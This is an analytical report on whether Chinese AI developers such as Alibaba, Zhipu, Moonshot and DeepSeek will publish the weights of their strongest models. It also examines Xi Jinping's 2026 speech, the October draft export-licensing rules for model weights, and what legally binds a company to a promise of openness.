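Alibaba's executives had made broad claims about openness before Wu's keynote. Zhou said in July 2024 that Qwen had achieved "full-size, full-modal open source", according to LongPort's *Alibaba Cloud's Zhou Jingren* (2024). A year later Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, made nearly the same claim in China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). Wu said in the keynote that Alibaba had open-sourced over 300 models "across all modalities and sizes".

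On the day Wu praised openness and called APIs primitive, outsiders could use Alibaba's largest and most capable model, Qwen3-Max, only through the company's API or chat service. The model has more than a trillion parameters, and Max is Alibaba's label for its top models. Alibaba had still not published the weights more than ten months later. *Anthropic's Watermarks, Grok 4.6 Surges, Qwen's Open Weights*, an August 2026 newsletter from The Batch, describes Qwen3.8-Max as the first Max model with downloadable weights, which means that every earlier Max model, including Qwen3.7-Max, had been closed.

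| Flagship | Launch | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Before July 2026 | Closed |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026, after a July preview | Open, with a reduced version |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed |

The exception began on 19 July 2026, when the Qwen team wrote on social media that Qwen3.8 was "going open-weight soon", as The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) reports. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 a few days earlier but had yet to release the weights. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that Alibaba partly wanted to disrupt its competitor's momentum. If so, Alibaba decided to open its flagship for the first time partly because of a competitor's announcement, and it could close the next one if the market changes.

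Alibaba kept this promise quickly. When it formally launched the model in early August, it said the weights would follow the next week (Yu Lei 于雷, 2026, *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*), and they did. But the published version handles only text, while Alibaba's hosted version also accepts images and video. The published version also lacks the full million-token context window, so it can consider less material at once, and it comes with a custom licence. Alibaba thus did what Liang had ruled out for DeepSeek, although the published Qwen3.8-Max was still among the most capable open models.

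A month later Alibaba released an upgraded version trained further for coding and office work, according to TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026). Unless Alibaba also published the new weights, anyone using the August weights now had an older model than Alibaba's customers.

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed and then released a small open model, returning to its older pattern of giving away smaller models and selling the largest.

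The leadership of the Qwen team changed over this period. KrASIA names Lin Junyang as its head in September 2025, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) calls him Qwen's technical lead in January 2026. By September 2026, Liu Dayiheng was in charge of Qwen's language models at Alibaba Token Hub, according to JawaPos' *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026). Qwen3-Max was closed under Lin and Qwen4-Max was closed under the new leadership, which suggests that the decision to keep the flagships closed is made higher up or follows from the business.

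### What Wu said afterwards

Wu presented his three stages again on 7 November 2025 at China's annual World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. This time he called the middle stage AGI and said the industry was entering it. According to *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025), Wu now considered AGI a present reality. Six weeks earlier he had spoken of it as still to come.

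That is the outlet's paraphrase, and Wu may have meant only that AGI had begun to take shape. Taken literally, it means that AGI arrived while Alibaba's best model was closed. Anyone who took the September speech as a promise to publish AGI would then have to conclude that Alibaba was already breaking it.

At Apsara in September 2026, Wu talked mostly about supply. According to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026), he estimated that machines did less than 3% of the world's thinking and would eventually do a thousand times as much as people. He named models, chips and clouds as the three pillars of this new era and said that Alibaba Cloud's data centres would exceed 20 gigawatts by 2032. Yicai Global's account doesn't mention open models, but they came up elsewhere at the conference. In *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, Li Xinma (李信马, 2026) counts more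 than 460 open Qwen models and notes that Alibaba had published Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model with the architecture planned for the next generation.

Wu was more specific than before about how to reach superintelligence. In Li Xinma's account, the route is recursive self-improvement, in which a model finds its own weaknesses, designs experiments, prepares data and judges the results. Alibaba (2026) said in its press release for the conference that Qwen3.8-Max had already done some of this, completing 33 rounds of improvement in a month of fully automated work, and that its score on the Artificial Analysis index had risen from 40 to 45.

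In a separate trial before the August launch, Alibaba gave Qwen3.8-Max a research paper on training language models, without the code. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) reports that the model spent about 125 hours on it, reproduced all six main results and then tested 18 ideas of its own. It beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on a mathematics benchmark.

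Alibaba reported these results itself, and they fall well short of the self-iteration Wu described in 2025. Qwen3.8-Max improved the later phases of its own training, but it did not design a successor, and nothing suggests that it learned from raw data about the physical world. Still, Alibaba had published the weights of a model that it says is capable of modest self-improvement. This is better evidence of willingness to release such models than anything in Wu's speeches, because he could have cited that ability as a reason to keep the model closed.

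Alibaba plans to expand Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, and Li Xinma quotes their purpose as moving towards superintelligence. Li's account of the roadmap mentions no plan to publish either model, which leaves open what Alibaba will do with them.

On 3 November 2026, Tsai told the Wuzhen conference that AI could become widespread only through open source (聯合新聞網, *開源才能普及！*, 2026). He said that Alibaba had adopted an open AI strategy three years earlier and had since published over 470 models. Eight days after the speech, Alibaba began selling early access to Qwen4-Max by subscription. Tsai's count can be accurate without including Qwen4-Max, the model customers most want.

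Wu spoke to financial analysts on 19 November, three days after the full launch of Qwen4-Max. According to IT之家's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026), he said that Alibaba was training its next model on its own chips and that designing chips and models together would lower the cost of computing. He was presenting results for July to September, the quarter in which Alibaba published its open flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. The cloud division's recurring revenue from outside customers had grown by 67% in a year. One quarter is not enough to show whether the open flagship contributed to that growth. Any harm it did was too small to stop the growth, but Alibaba still kept its next flagship closed.

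## Leaders who treat openness as a means or avoid it

Wu defended openness as good for a cloud company. Other Chinese AI leaders reason similarly. They publish models to win users, set standards or speed up research, without promising to do so forever. A few say little about openness.

### The AGI-Next meeting

On 10 January 2026 Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing. The speakers included Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist; Yang Zhilin of Moonshot; Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead; and Yao Shunyu, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tencent. DeepSeek did not attend, apparently because it was busy with a new model.

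Nobody promises an open AGI in either of two English translations of the discussion, one by ChinaTalk and the other in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, though it would have been a natural place to do so. But ChinaTalk cut the discussion by half, and in both versions the moderator asks about markets, methods and China's chances of taking the lead, not about publishing AGI.

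Tang used his talk to temper excitement about Chinese open models, arguing that leading among open models is a poor measure of progress towards AGI. He said the latest releases might make people think China had overtaken the United States, but most American models are closed, so the comparison leaves out the strongest competitors. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says the gap "might still be widening" and that Chinese developers were partly making themselves feel good. In Geopolitechs' milder version, the gap may not have narrowed. Tang was not arguing against publishing weights, and said in the same talk that his team had learned what to fix from users' complaints about the open GLM-4.5.

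Tang compared the road to AGI to a child's development. He said models had first memorised the world's knowledge and then learned to reason, but still had to combine the senses as people do, remember, keep learning and reflect on themselves. He also used the word "superintelligence", for a machine that stores more than people, writes more complex programs and searches faster, and so perhaps exceeds them "in certain areas". That is a low bar, since computers have long beaten people in certain areas. A company that promised to publish superintelligence would therefore be committing to much less under Tang's definition than under Wu's.

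Lin gave the most practical account of why a company publishes models. He said Qwen had started in August 2023 and much of what followed happened by chance. His team had a 1.8-billion-parameter model that it used only for experiments. A junior colleague wanted to publish it because many students could not afford to run experiments on the 7-billion-parameter version, and a smaller one might help them graduate on time. Phone makers then asked for a model between the two sizes. Outside developers helped in return by noticing that when Qwen's image editor removed a person from a picture, everything else shifted slightly, which the team then fixed.

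Like Wu's plan, these reasons favour publishing small models. Students and phone makers could not run Alibaba's largest one anyway.

When the moderator asked how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in three to five years, Lin said 20% and called that very optimistic. He estimated that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power and spent much of it on research, while his own team used most of its computing power to serve customers. In Geopolitechs' translation, he also worried about models that decide for themselves what to do. He was more afraid of a model doing something wrong than saying something wrong, and thought developers would have to teach it values as parents teach a child. He did not connect this to open weights, although anyone who downloads a model can try to undo that teaching.

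Yao was more hopeful about China's chances, which he called quite high if it could make advanced chips, build a stronger business market and find more people willing to take big risks. He thought AI had already begun to improve itself, citing a figure that Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the Claude project's code, and he expected gradual change. Neither translation includes any comment from him on open models. He said business customers pay far more for the best model, perhaps $200 a month against $20 or $50 for a weaker one, because they lose time checking a weaker model's work. If he is right, a developer that publishes its strongest model gives up its most valuable product, though Yao did not draw that conclusion.

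Yang spoke but did not join the panel, so nobody asked him about the gap. ChinaTalk only summarises his talk, which was mostly about training methods. He ended with an answer from his company's model, Kimi, on why people should keep developing AGI. The answer was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear should not stop progress. This is an argument for building AGI, and it leaves open who should have the weights.

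### Zhipu: as open as possible

By July 2026 Tang supported openness much more warmly. He wrote in a staff memo that powerful AI should remain broadly accessible and not belong to a select few, and that real security comes from participation, sharing and oversight, not technological barriers. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*, which carries Bloomberg's account of the memo, reports that he described Zhipu as reaching higher with one hand while "making frontier capabilities as open and widely accessible as possible" with the other.

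*Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) calls Tang's statement an unambiguous case for openness. The case is strong because "frontier capabilities" seems to include Zhipu's best model. But "as possible" leaves Zhipu free to decide later that something is not possible, for commercial, legal or safety reasons. The source is fairly good for a statement of this kind, since Tang wrote the text himself and Bloomberg's reporters saw it. However, he was addressing his employees, not making a commitment to outsiders.

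Tang also wrote that for two years Zhipu would not chase quick money from AI applications and would work on long tasks, autonomous agents and fully self-training models, which are close to self-iteration. He wants frontier capabilities to be as open as possible, but in Bloomberg's account he does not say that a self-training model would be open. He also recalled Zhipu's founding principle that AI should serve national strategic purposes. The company began with state backing, and if the government ever decided that an open model harmed those purposes, that principle would conflict with Tang's support for openness.

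In the text that Li and Wen excerpted from his May investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng said Zhipu's openness had "一种被迫的感觉" ("a feeling of being forced"), whereas DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start.

Zhipu's business offers some support for this. The company used to build customised systems for Chinese clients and has been moving towards selling its models to users worldwide, according to The Business Times' *China’s Zhipu unveils new AI model, jolting race with DeepSeek*. Developers abroad unfamiliar with the company are more likely to try a model they can download for free. After the January 2026 stock-market listing, Tang told his staff that "DeepSeek was a wake-up call", but he concluded that Zhipu should return to fundamental research, not that it should publish more.

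But Liang was describing a competitor to people who were deciding whether to give him money. It was also easier for him to say that openness was always the intention, because no shareholder was asking what it earned. A hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's first three years, while Zhipu raised money from outside investors early on and then from the stock market.

Zhipu's reasons matter less to users than its licences do. It published GLM-5.2, its best model at the time, on terms that let anyone use it commercially for free. A company that publishes its models under pressure can license them as generously as one that does so by choice. But it would be more likely to stop once the pressure ended, for instance if Zhipu had enough customers who would pay for a closed model. By July Zhipu's annual recurring revenue had reached $1 billion, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic,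 OpenAI in coding with new AI model*.

Zhipu has since waited between announcing a model and publishing it. In August it announced GLM-5.3 and promised the weights within two weeks. On 23 November GLM-5.4 appeared in the menu of its paid coding service, before the company had published a full technical description. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) doesn't mention weights. This omission isn't evidence that Zhipu will keep the model closed, but paying customers did get it first.

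The company has also used openness to repair its reputation. TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026) reports that it published the code of its ZCode software in September after apologising for how it had handled data. Publishing code lets outsiders check what a program does with their data.

### Moonshot: open models as a standard

Yang made his case for open models at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing on 25 March 2026. According to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), he said that models like his company's Kimi K2.5 were becoming a new standard because hardware makers often have to prove their products' performance on open models. Moonshot benefits if chip companies tune their products for Kimi, because its models then become cheaper and faster to use without any work by Moonshot. The benefit lasts only while its open models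 are good enough for hardware makers to care about, so Yang has a reason to keep publishing strong ones.

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July, it gave the broader aims of spreading cutting-edge AI and promoting research into AGI, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. K3 ranked fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, so Moonshot was giving away a model that could compete with most closed ones.

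Moonshot's licence for K3 sets a condition for companies that sell access to models as a service. According to the clause Willison (2026) quotes, such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months. Willison gives Moonshot credit for consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source".

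The condition protects Moonshot from a large cloud company that might take the weights and sell the same service. Liang counts on DeepSeek's lower running costs to deter such companies, while Moonshot relies on a contract. Seven providers were soon offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. Most charged the same as Moonshot, so publishing the weights had not set off a price war there.

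Moonshot has also tried to make a model safer before release by removing dangerous data related to hacking. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important test of cyber skills. Removing the data may have made the model less dangerous, but it evidently did not stop the model from learning to hack. If filtering works no better on later models, Moonshot will have to choose between releasing a model with dangerous skills and withholding it. Yang's remarks about standards don't help with that choice.

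### Openness to bring AGI sooner

Engineers from three companies linked openness to AGI most directly at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026. Open source was the main theme, and China's internet regulator co-hosts the event, so speakers had good reason to praise open source. China Youth Daily's *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* ("In Wuzhen, a dialogue on the future of open-source AI", 2026) nevertheless includes some disagreement.

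When the host asked why companies gave away models, including many of their best, DeepSeek research engineer Gao Xi answered, "我们想要AGI更快到来" ("We want AGI to arrive sooner"). If AGI was more than ten years away, he wanted it to arrive within one. He said that a company could stay ahead for a while by shutting out its competitors, but that this would delay the benefits for everyone. In 聯合新聞網's *AI開源助攻AGI發展？* (2026), he also said that researchers who find a cheaper or better method should publish it quickly so that others can test it, and that it matters little which company reaches AGI first.

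Gao's answer is valuable because he gave it on the record. It agrees with what Liang reportedly told investors in private, that DeepSeek's goal of AGI requires openness. But Gao is a research engineer and cannot make commitments for the company, and his reason, like Liang's restraint argument, no longer applies once AGI exists. His hope that more people will benefit could still be a reason for openness after that, although people can benefit from a model through an app without having its weights.

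Feng Wen, chief architect at MiniMax, another Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, also linked openness to AGI. She said that companies now share experimental data and engineering changes as well as weights, and that this saves others from repeating failed experiments and moves the field towards AGI faster. Sharing all of this is closer to open source in the strict sense than releasing weights alone. She does not say in either account whether MiniMax would publish its strongest model.

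Liu Dayiheng of Qwen talked most about danger. He conceded that releasing open weights is permanent and that their safeguards can be removed, but he objected to a proposal to grade models by ability and restrict access to the strongest. He argued that graders probably underestimate today's models, because better training techniques may unlock more of their potential years from now. He therefore wanted laws and industry rules to address the danger from outside the model.

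Liu is right that a grade given on release day may be too low. But if published models have undiscovered abilities and can't be recalled, that is also a reason to publish fewer of them. Alibaba kept its flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed.

Gao's reply on safety also contained a possible exception. He said closed models can be misused too, and that many companies deal with such risks by analysing their models and by "限制模型开源能力", roughly "limiting the abilities of open models". The phrase is vague, but it could mean that developers weaken a model before publishing it, which Liang told his investors DeepSeek does not do.

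The table puts the three questions from the opening section to the speakers at both events, taking their later statements into account.

| Speaker | Names AGI or superintelligence? | Covers the strongest model? | Conditions or exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | Yes, but separately from openness | Apparently, as "frontier capabilities" | "As possible" |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | AGI research is one of the company's aims in publishing K3 | K3 was the flagship; no promise about later models | Large hosting companies need an agreement |
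| Lin Junyang, then at Qwen | AGI, separately from openness | No, his reasons concern small models | None stated |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | Superintelligence, separately from openness | No statement on openness | None stated |
| Gao Xi, DeepSeek | AGI is his reason for openness | Not specified | Possibly limits on some abilities |
| Feng Wen, MiniMax | Openness speeds up progress to AGI | Not specified | None stated |
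| Liu Dayiheng, Qwen | Openness and governance together help reach AGI | Opposes restrictions by strength, but promises nothing | Laws and industry rules |

Gao, Feng, Liu and Moonshot all treat AGI as something that openness will help achieve, but none of them says whether AGI itself will be open. Tang comes closest to stating a general principle that would cover AGI itself. Yao's silence at AGI-Next is not evidence of Tencent's plans, particularly since China Youth Daily counts Tencent's Hunyuan models among those that have stuck to open source.

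### Baidu and ByteDance

In 2024, the same year Liang ruled out closing DeepSeek's models, Robin Li of Baidu argued that closed models were better. In 2025 Li announced an open release, and Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family.

Li stated his first position as publicly as most leaders promise openness, and he changed it after about a year. He may have had good reasons, since a leader who learns that customers want open models should respond. The same willingness to respond could lead a company that now publishes its models to stop. Releasing the Ernie 4.5 family also did not commit Baidu to publishing its later models, including any AGI.

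ByteDance publishes some models but keeps the leading Doubao models closed. Liang said he could not see what ByteDance gained by keeping them closed. Yao's remarks at AGI-Next suggest an answer, although he was not discussing openness. He named Doubao, along with ChatGPT, as a consumer product in which the model and the app develop together. People who use such an app don't need the weights, so publishing them would attract few of these users to ByteDance. But a competitor could put the published model into its own popular app, as one of Liang's investors feared Tencent might do with DeepSeek's.

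ByteDance thus has an ordinary commercial reason to keep Doubao closed, which would apply even if nobody expected AGI. Keeping it closed does not show that ByteDance considers openness dangerous. Neither that decision nor the company's release of smaller open models shows whether it would publish an AGI if it built one.

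## What Beijing says about open models and what it has considered restricting

Liang, Wu and Tang can publish only what the party-state allows. In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly encouraged open source, ten days after Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. In October the government proposed requiring export licences for the weights of such models and granting them automatically when a company open-sources its work. Open source would remain official policy, but companies would need a licence to release those weights.

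### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, his first time attending in person. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) calls the speech Xi's most detailed discussion of AI to date.

The first of Xi's four points was about openness. He urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, the official English version), but did not mention open source again. The second was about risk. He said AI must be "secure and controllable", and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it under human control. He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, which Sheehan reads as a criticism of the United States.

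Xi returned to control near the end of his speech, saying in the English version that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (Xi, 2026), he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly these measures must improve ("防范失控的措施越要及时完善"), a link missing from the English version. Liang and Wu both expect AI to speed up its own development, and by Xi's reasoning controls should tighten as it does.

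Xi did not mention AGI or superintelligence, and he did not distinguish a company's strongest model from its others. He spoke of encouraging open source, which is weaker than guaranteeing that companies may open-source their models.

### Endorsement or unsettled balance

Many journalists took the speech as an endorsement of open models. Quartz (2026) wrote that Xi had framed China as the leading advocate of open-source AI. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) went further, reporting that he had vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open models, but the speech contains no such vow. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, relaying a BBC report, was more careful, reporting that analysts called open source the keyword of China's story about its AI.

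The timing supports this reading better than the text does. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which it presented as the world's largest open model, to coincide with the conference. The introduction to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments published at Stanford, calls the release "seemingly coordinated". It would have been odd for officials to let Moonshot promote the model that week if they were about to stop such releases.

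Webster disagrees that Xi committed China to open weights whatever the risk. He reads the first two points together, as a version of Xi's 2014 statement that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. Under China's rules on generative AI, the state must likewise give both equal emphasis. In Webster's view, the government knows the two can conflict, insists on both, and has not decided how to balance them. The slogan "open source and openness", which dates from 2017, doesn't settle how to balance them either.

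Sheehan's reading is close to Webster's. He notes that Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contained a very similar line, so Xi was restating existing policy. Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully set on openness. He also thinks the classical saying that opened Xi's conclusion, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes", may hint that the plan could change, though he warns that he may be over-reading it.

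The closing words about control are also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in the DigiChina collection that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She thinks he probably meant AI systems that misbehave. But "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Concern about any of these could justify restricting open weights.

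Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China believes Xi reaffirmed open source because its popularity abroad gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. In the same comment, she predicts more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish, which would be compatible with Xi's speech.

### The talks that Reuters reported

In a story carried by Business Standard on 7 July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with technology companies over the previous month about restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended, as did officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Reuters did not list DeepSeek or Moonshot as attending, but it did not say that its list was complete.

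The whole account comes from three unnamed people. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carries the same report, attributes to two of them the most important claim, that the limits could cover both closed and more open models. Two also said that the scope was still under discussion and that restrictions might apply only to future models. Only one described proposals to treat leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and to restrict who can fund AI start-ups. Neither the two government bodies nor the three companies answered Reuters' questions.

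Officials had not decided whether to impose any restriction or when it would begin. Reuters could not find out how one would work, but pointed to a non-binding proposal from May as a possible template. Chinese legal experts had suggested three tiers for open-source AI at a roundtable summarised in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would make a simple filing for basic tools and undergo a security review for more advanced ones. They would be barred from releasing the most sensitive frontier models publicly, or allowed to offer them only within China.

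Eight days after Xi's speech, Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) reported that regulators led by the commerce ministry were still consulting AI and chip companies on tighter export controls.

### The October draft

The talks led to a draft rule, Announcement No. 48, which the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published on 16 October. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Companies could not export a prohibited technology and would need a licence to export a restricted one. In answers to questions about the draft, reprinted by the news site IT之家 (ITHome), the commerce ministry said it had listened to the main companies beforehand. This is consistent with Reuters' account but doesn't confirm who attended the talks.

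Model weights are on the restricted list, so a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

1. The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. No released Chinese model was estimated to have reached this by 20 October, and the largest training runs were at about a fifth of it.
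2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen3.8-Max all do.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations. The ranking can concern overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, safety, training efficiency or something else, and the draft names no ranking body.

DeepSeek had no model above 2 trillion parameters, but the third test is so broad that its best model could easily qualify. Because that test is relative, it would continue to cover the leading Chinese models as the field advanced. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated, so older models would drop off the list.

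Reports differ on how many models the tests cover. In Bloomberg's account, published in The Straits Times as *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the size test applies only to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm writing in Chinese, and ChinaTalk both treat training on important data as a separate reason for requiring a licence, so a very large model would need one whatever data its developer had used.

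Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls, so nobody would need a licence for weights already online. A company that wanted to open-source a new model would automatically get a licence, more or less on filing ("即报即出"). Foreigners' use of a restricted model through an API, website or app would not count as a technology export.

This is narrower than what Reuters' sources described, since overseas customers could keep using even the most advanced closed models. It also slightly favours closed models. Alibaba could sell access to Qwen4-Max abroad without a licence but would need one to publish the weights, because the model has 2.4 trillion parameters.

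The announcement immediately required companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final catalogue comes into force. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions. The announcement doesn't explicitly classify publishing weights as an export, but the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

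On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered smoothly and had completed open releases and overseas licensing. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* repeats the claim but does not name the models. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that people abroad already used DeepSeek's models, so registration did not open a new market for the company. State media had an interest in reassuring foreign customers, but if the claim is accurate, two companies completed the new procedure within a week.

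The comment period closed on 15 November. Two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the catalogue as a draft and warned companies not to rely on the automatic licences yet. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), published by the American law firm Akin on 20 November, says the ministry had not released all the details of these easier procedures. It also describes the list of technologies and the activities companies must register as unsettled.

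### How companies responded

In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in mid-November that Chinese developers were releasing models with weaker hacking skills. Tencent removed some of these skills from its Hy4 model, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft gives them a reason to do so, because it would prohibit the export of certain AI technologies for generating malicious code, and an automatic licence would not cover prohibited exports. But safety worries were growing before October, and Z.ai carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

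If companies continue to do this, they could publish their flagship models while keeping more capable versions for themselves, and the claim "our strongest model is open" would no longer be strictly true.

Ding and Anderson also mention that Alibaba released its new Qwen flagship without publishing the weights. The draft may have influenced that decision, but it probably wasn't the main cause. Alibaba usually keeps its Max models closed, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro while the same draft was open for comment.

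### The case for Beijing's position

Beijing's policies of encouraging open source and licensing the best models are largely compatible, because they mostly concern different things. The ministry says companies could still export the vast majority of AI technology freely. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the spokesperson defended the controls with the example of AI that writes and alters malicious code, which terrorists or criminals could use against power grids or government systems. Someone can support open source and still want a check on such AI, and the check has to come before release because a developer cannot recall published weights.

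Other countries also use such controls. The United States had cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June, and ChinaTalk notes that the 10²⁶ threshold matches one in a 2023 American executive order. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* cites South Korea, which requires companies to declare exports of listed technologies and get approval for them. The newspaper belongs to the party, so its comparison is advocacy.

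Beijing's support for openness is also believable because China benefits from it. According to Webster, open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut expensive American rivals. Webster adds that they let companies short of chips reach users they could not serve from their own machines. These benefits give the government good reason to approve most releases, and throughout 2026 it let companies publish some of their best models.

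This case depends too much on what "automatic" means. If officials approve every open release as soon as it is filed, they learn which models are leaving the country but cannot stop the dangerous ones. If they can refuse, approval is not automatic, and a company cannot promise in advance that its next model will be open. The ministry has not yet said which it intends, and the answer would matter most for a model much more capable than any today.

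The ministry's explanation supports Webster's reading of Xi. It gives two main reasons for the AI controls, to keep AI "安全可控" ("secure and controllable") and to "鼓励开源开放、合作共享" ("encourage open source, openness, cooperation and sharing"). The second phrase repeats the words Xi had used to encourage open source. Sheehan had predicted in July that people across the system would use Xi's words to advance their own goals, and three months later the ministry quoted Xi's praise of openness in support of a licensing system.

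### The order of events in 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Legal experts propose three tiers of rules for open-source AI |
| 20 May | Liang tells investors that DeepSeek's strongest model will probably be open |
| June to early July | The Ministry of Commerce meets Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai |
| 7 July | Reuters reports the meetings |
| 17 July | Xi speaks in Shanghai |
| 22 July | The transcript of Liang's meeting spreads online |
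| July and August | Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai publish the weights of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 |
| 16 October | The two ministries publish the draft, and registration begins |
| 3 November | Tsai and engineers from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Qwen discuss open source in Wuzhen |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 15 November | The comment period ends |
| 16 November | Alibaba fully launches Qwen4-Max without weights |

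Liang spoke almost two months before Xi's speech, although his words became public five days after it. He also spoke before anyone had proposed a licence for publishing a model like his and, on Reuters' timing, before the ministry's meetings began. He was therefore neither echoing Xi nor defending against the restrictions in the news.

When Tsai spoke in Wuzhen on 3 November, the draft had already been public for more than two weeks and companies could still ask for changes. His claim that AI could become widespread only through open source repeated official policy at an official event, but it also served as an argument for keeping the new licences easy to get.

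## What holds a company to a promise of openness, and how earlier promises fared

Even if officials approve every release, a company can still keep its next model to itself, and outsiders would have little to sue over. How reliable a founder's promise of release is therefore depends on what he would lose by breaking it. OpenAI and Meta both became less open than they had once suggested. DeepSeek has kept publishing its models, but in December 2026 it set out in writing when it would hold one back.

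### What could enforce a promise

A contract would bind a company most firmly, but a speech or an interview does not create one. The closest legal analogy to such a promise is a promised gift. Under Article 658 of China's Civil Code, a donor can generally withdraw a promised gift until the property changes hands, except for notarised gifts and some charitable ones. A large customer could contract to pay a developer to publish its next model, but a customer that rich would more likely want exclusive access.

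A company can also write openness into its charter, as OpenAI's founders did in 2015. Its certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek" and "when applicable" left the decision to the directors. By contrast, Liang told his investors that nobody had ever written down DeepSeek's vision.

Investors can demand commitments in return for their money. DeepSeek's outside investors reportedly have no votes, according to China Newsweek's *再次炸场，梁文锋的克制与代价* (2026), so they can't make Liang close his models or keep them open. If DeepSeek lists its shares, it will have to describe its plans in a prospectus and could be liable for misleading investors. But a company can usually change plans it described honestly.

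The model licence has legal force, but only for models already released. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Model License*, a machine-generated summary, explains that anyone may use, modify, distribute, sublicense and sell the licensed material as long as they keep the copyright and permission notices. A hospital that downloaded R1 can keep running it whatever DeepSeek does next, but the licence gives it no right to a corrected version or a successor. DeepSeek could close its next model without breaching any licence it has granted.

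Liang's two-thirds stake lets him stop anyone else from ending the company's openness, but it doesn't stop him from ending it himself. Mark Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and he changed its position on openness himself.

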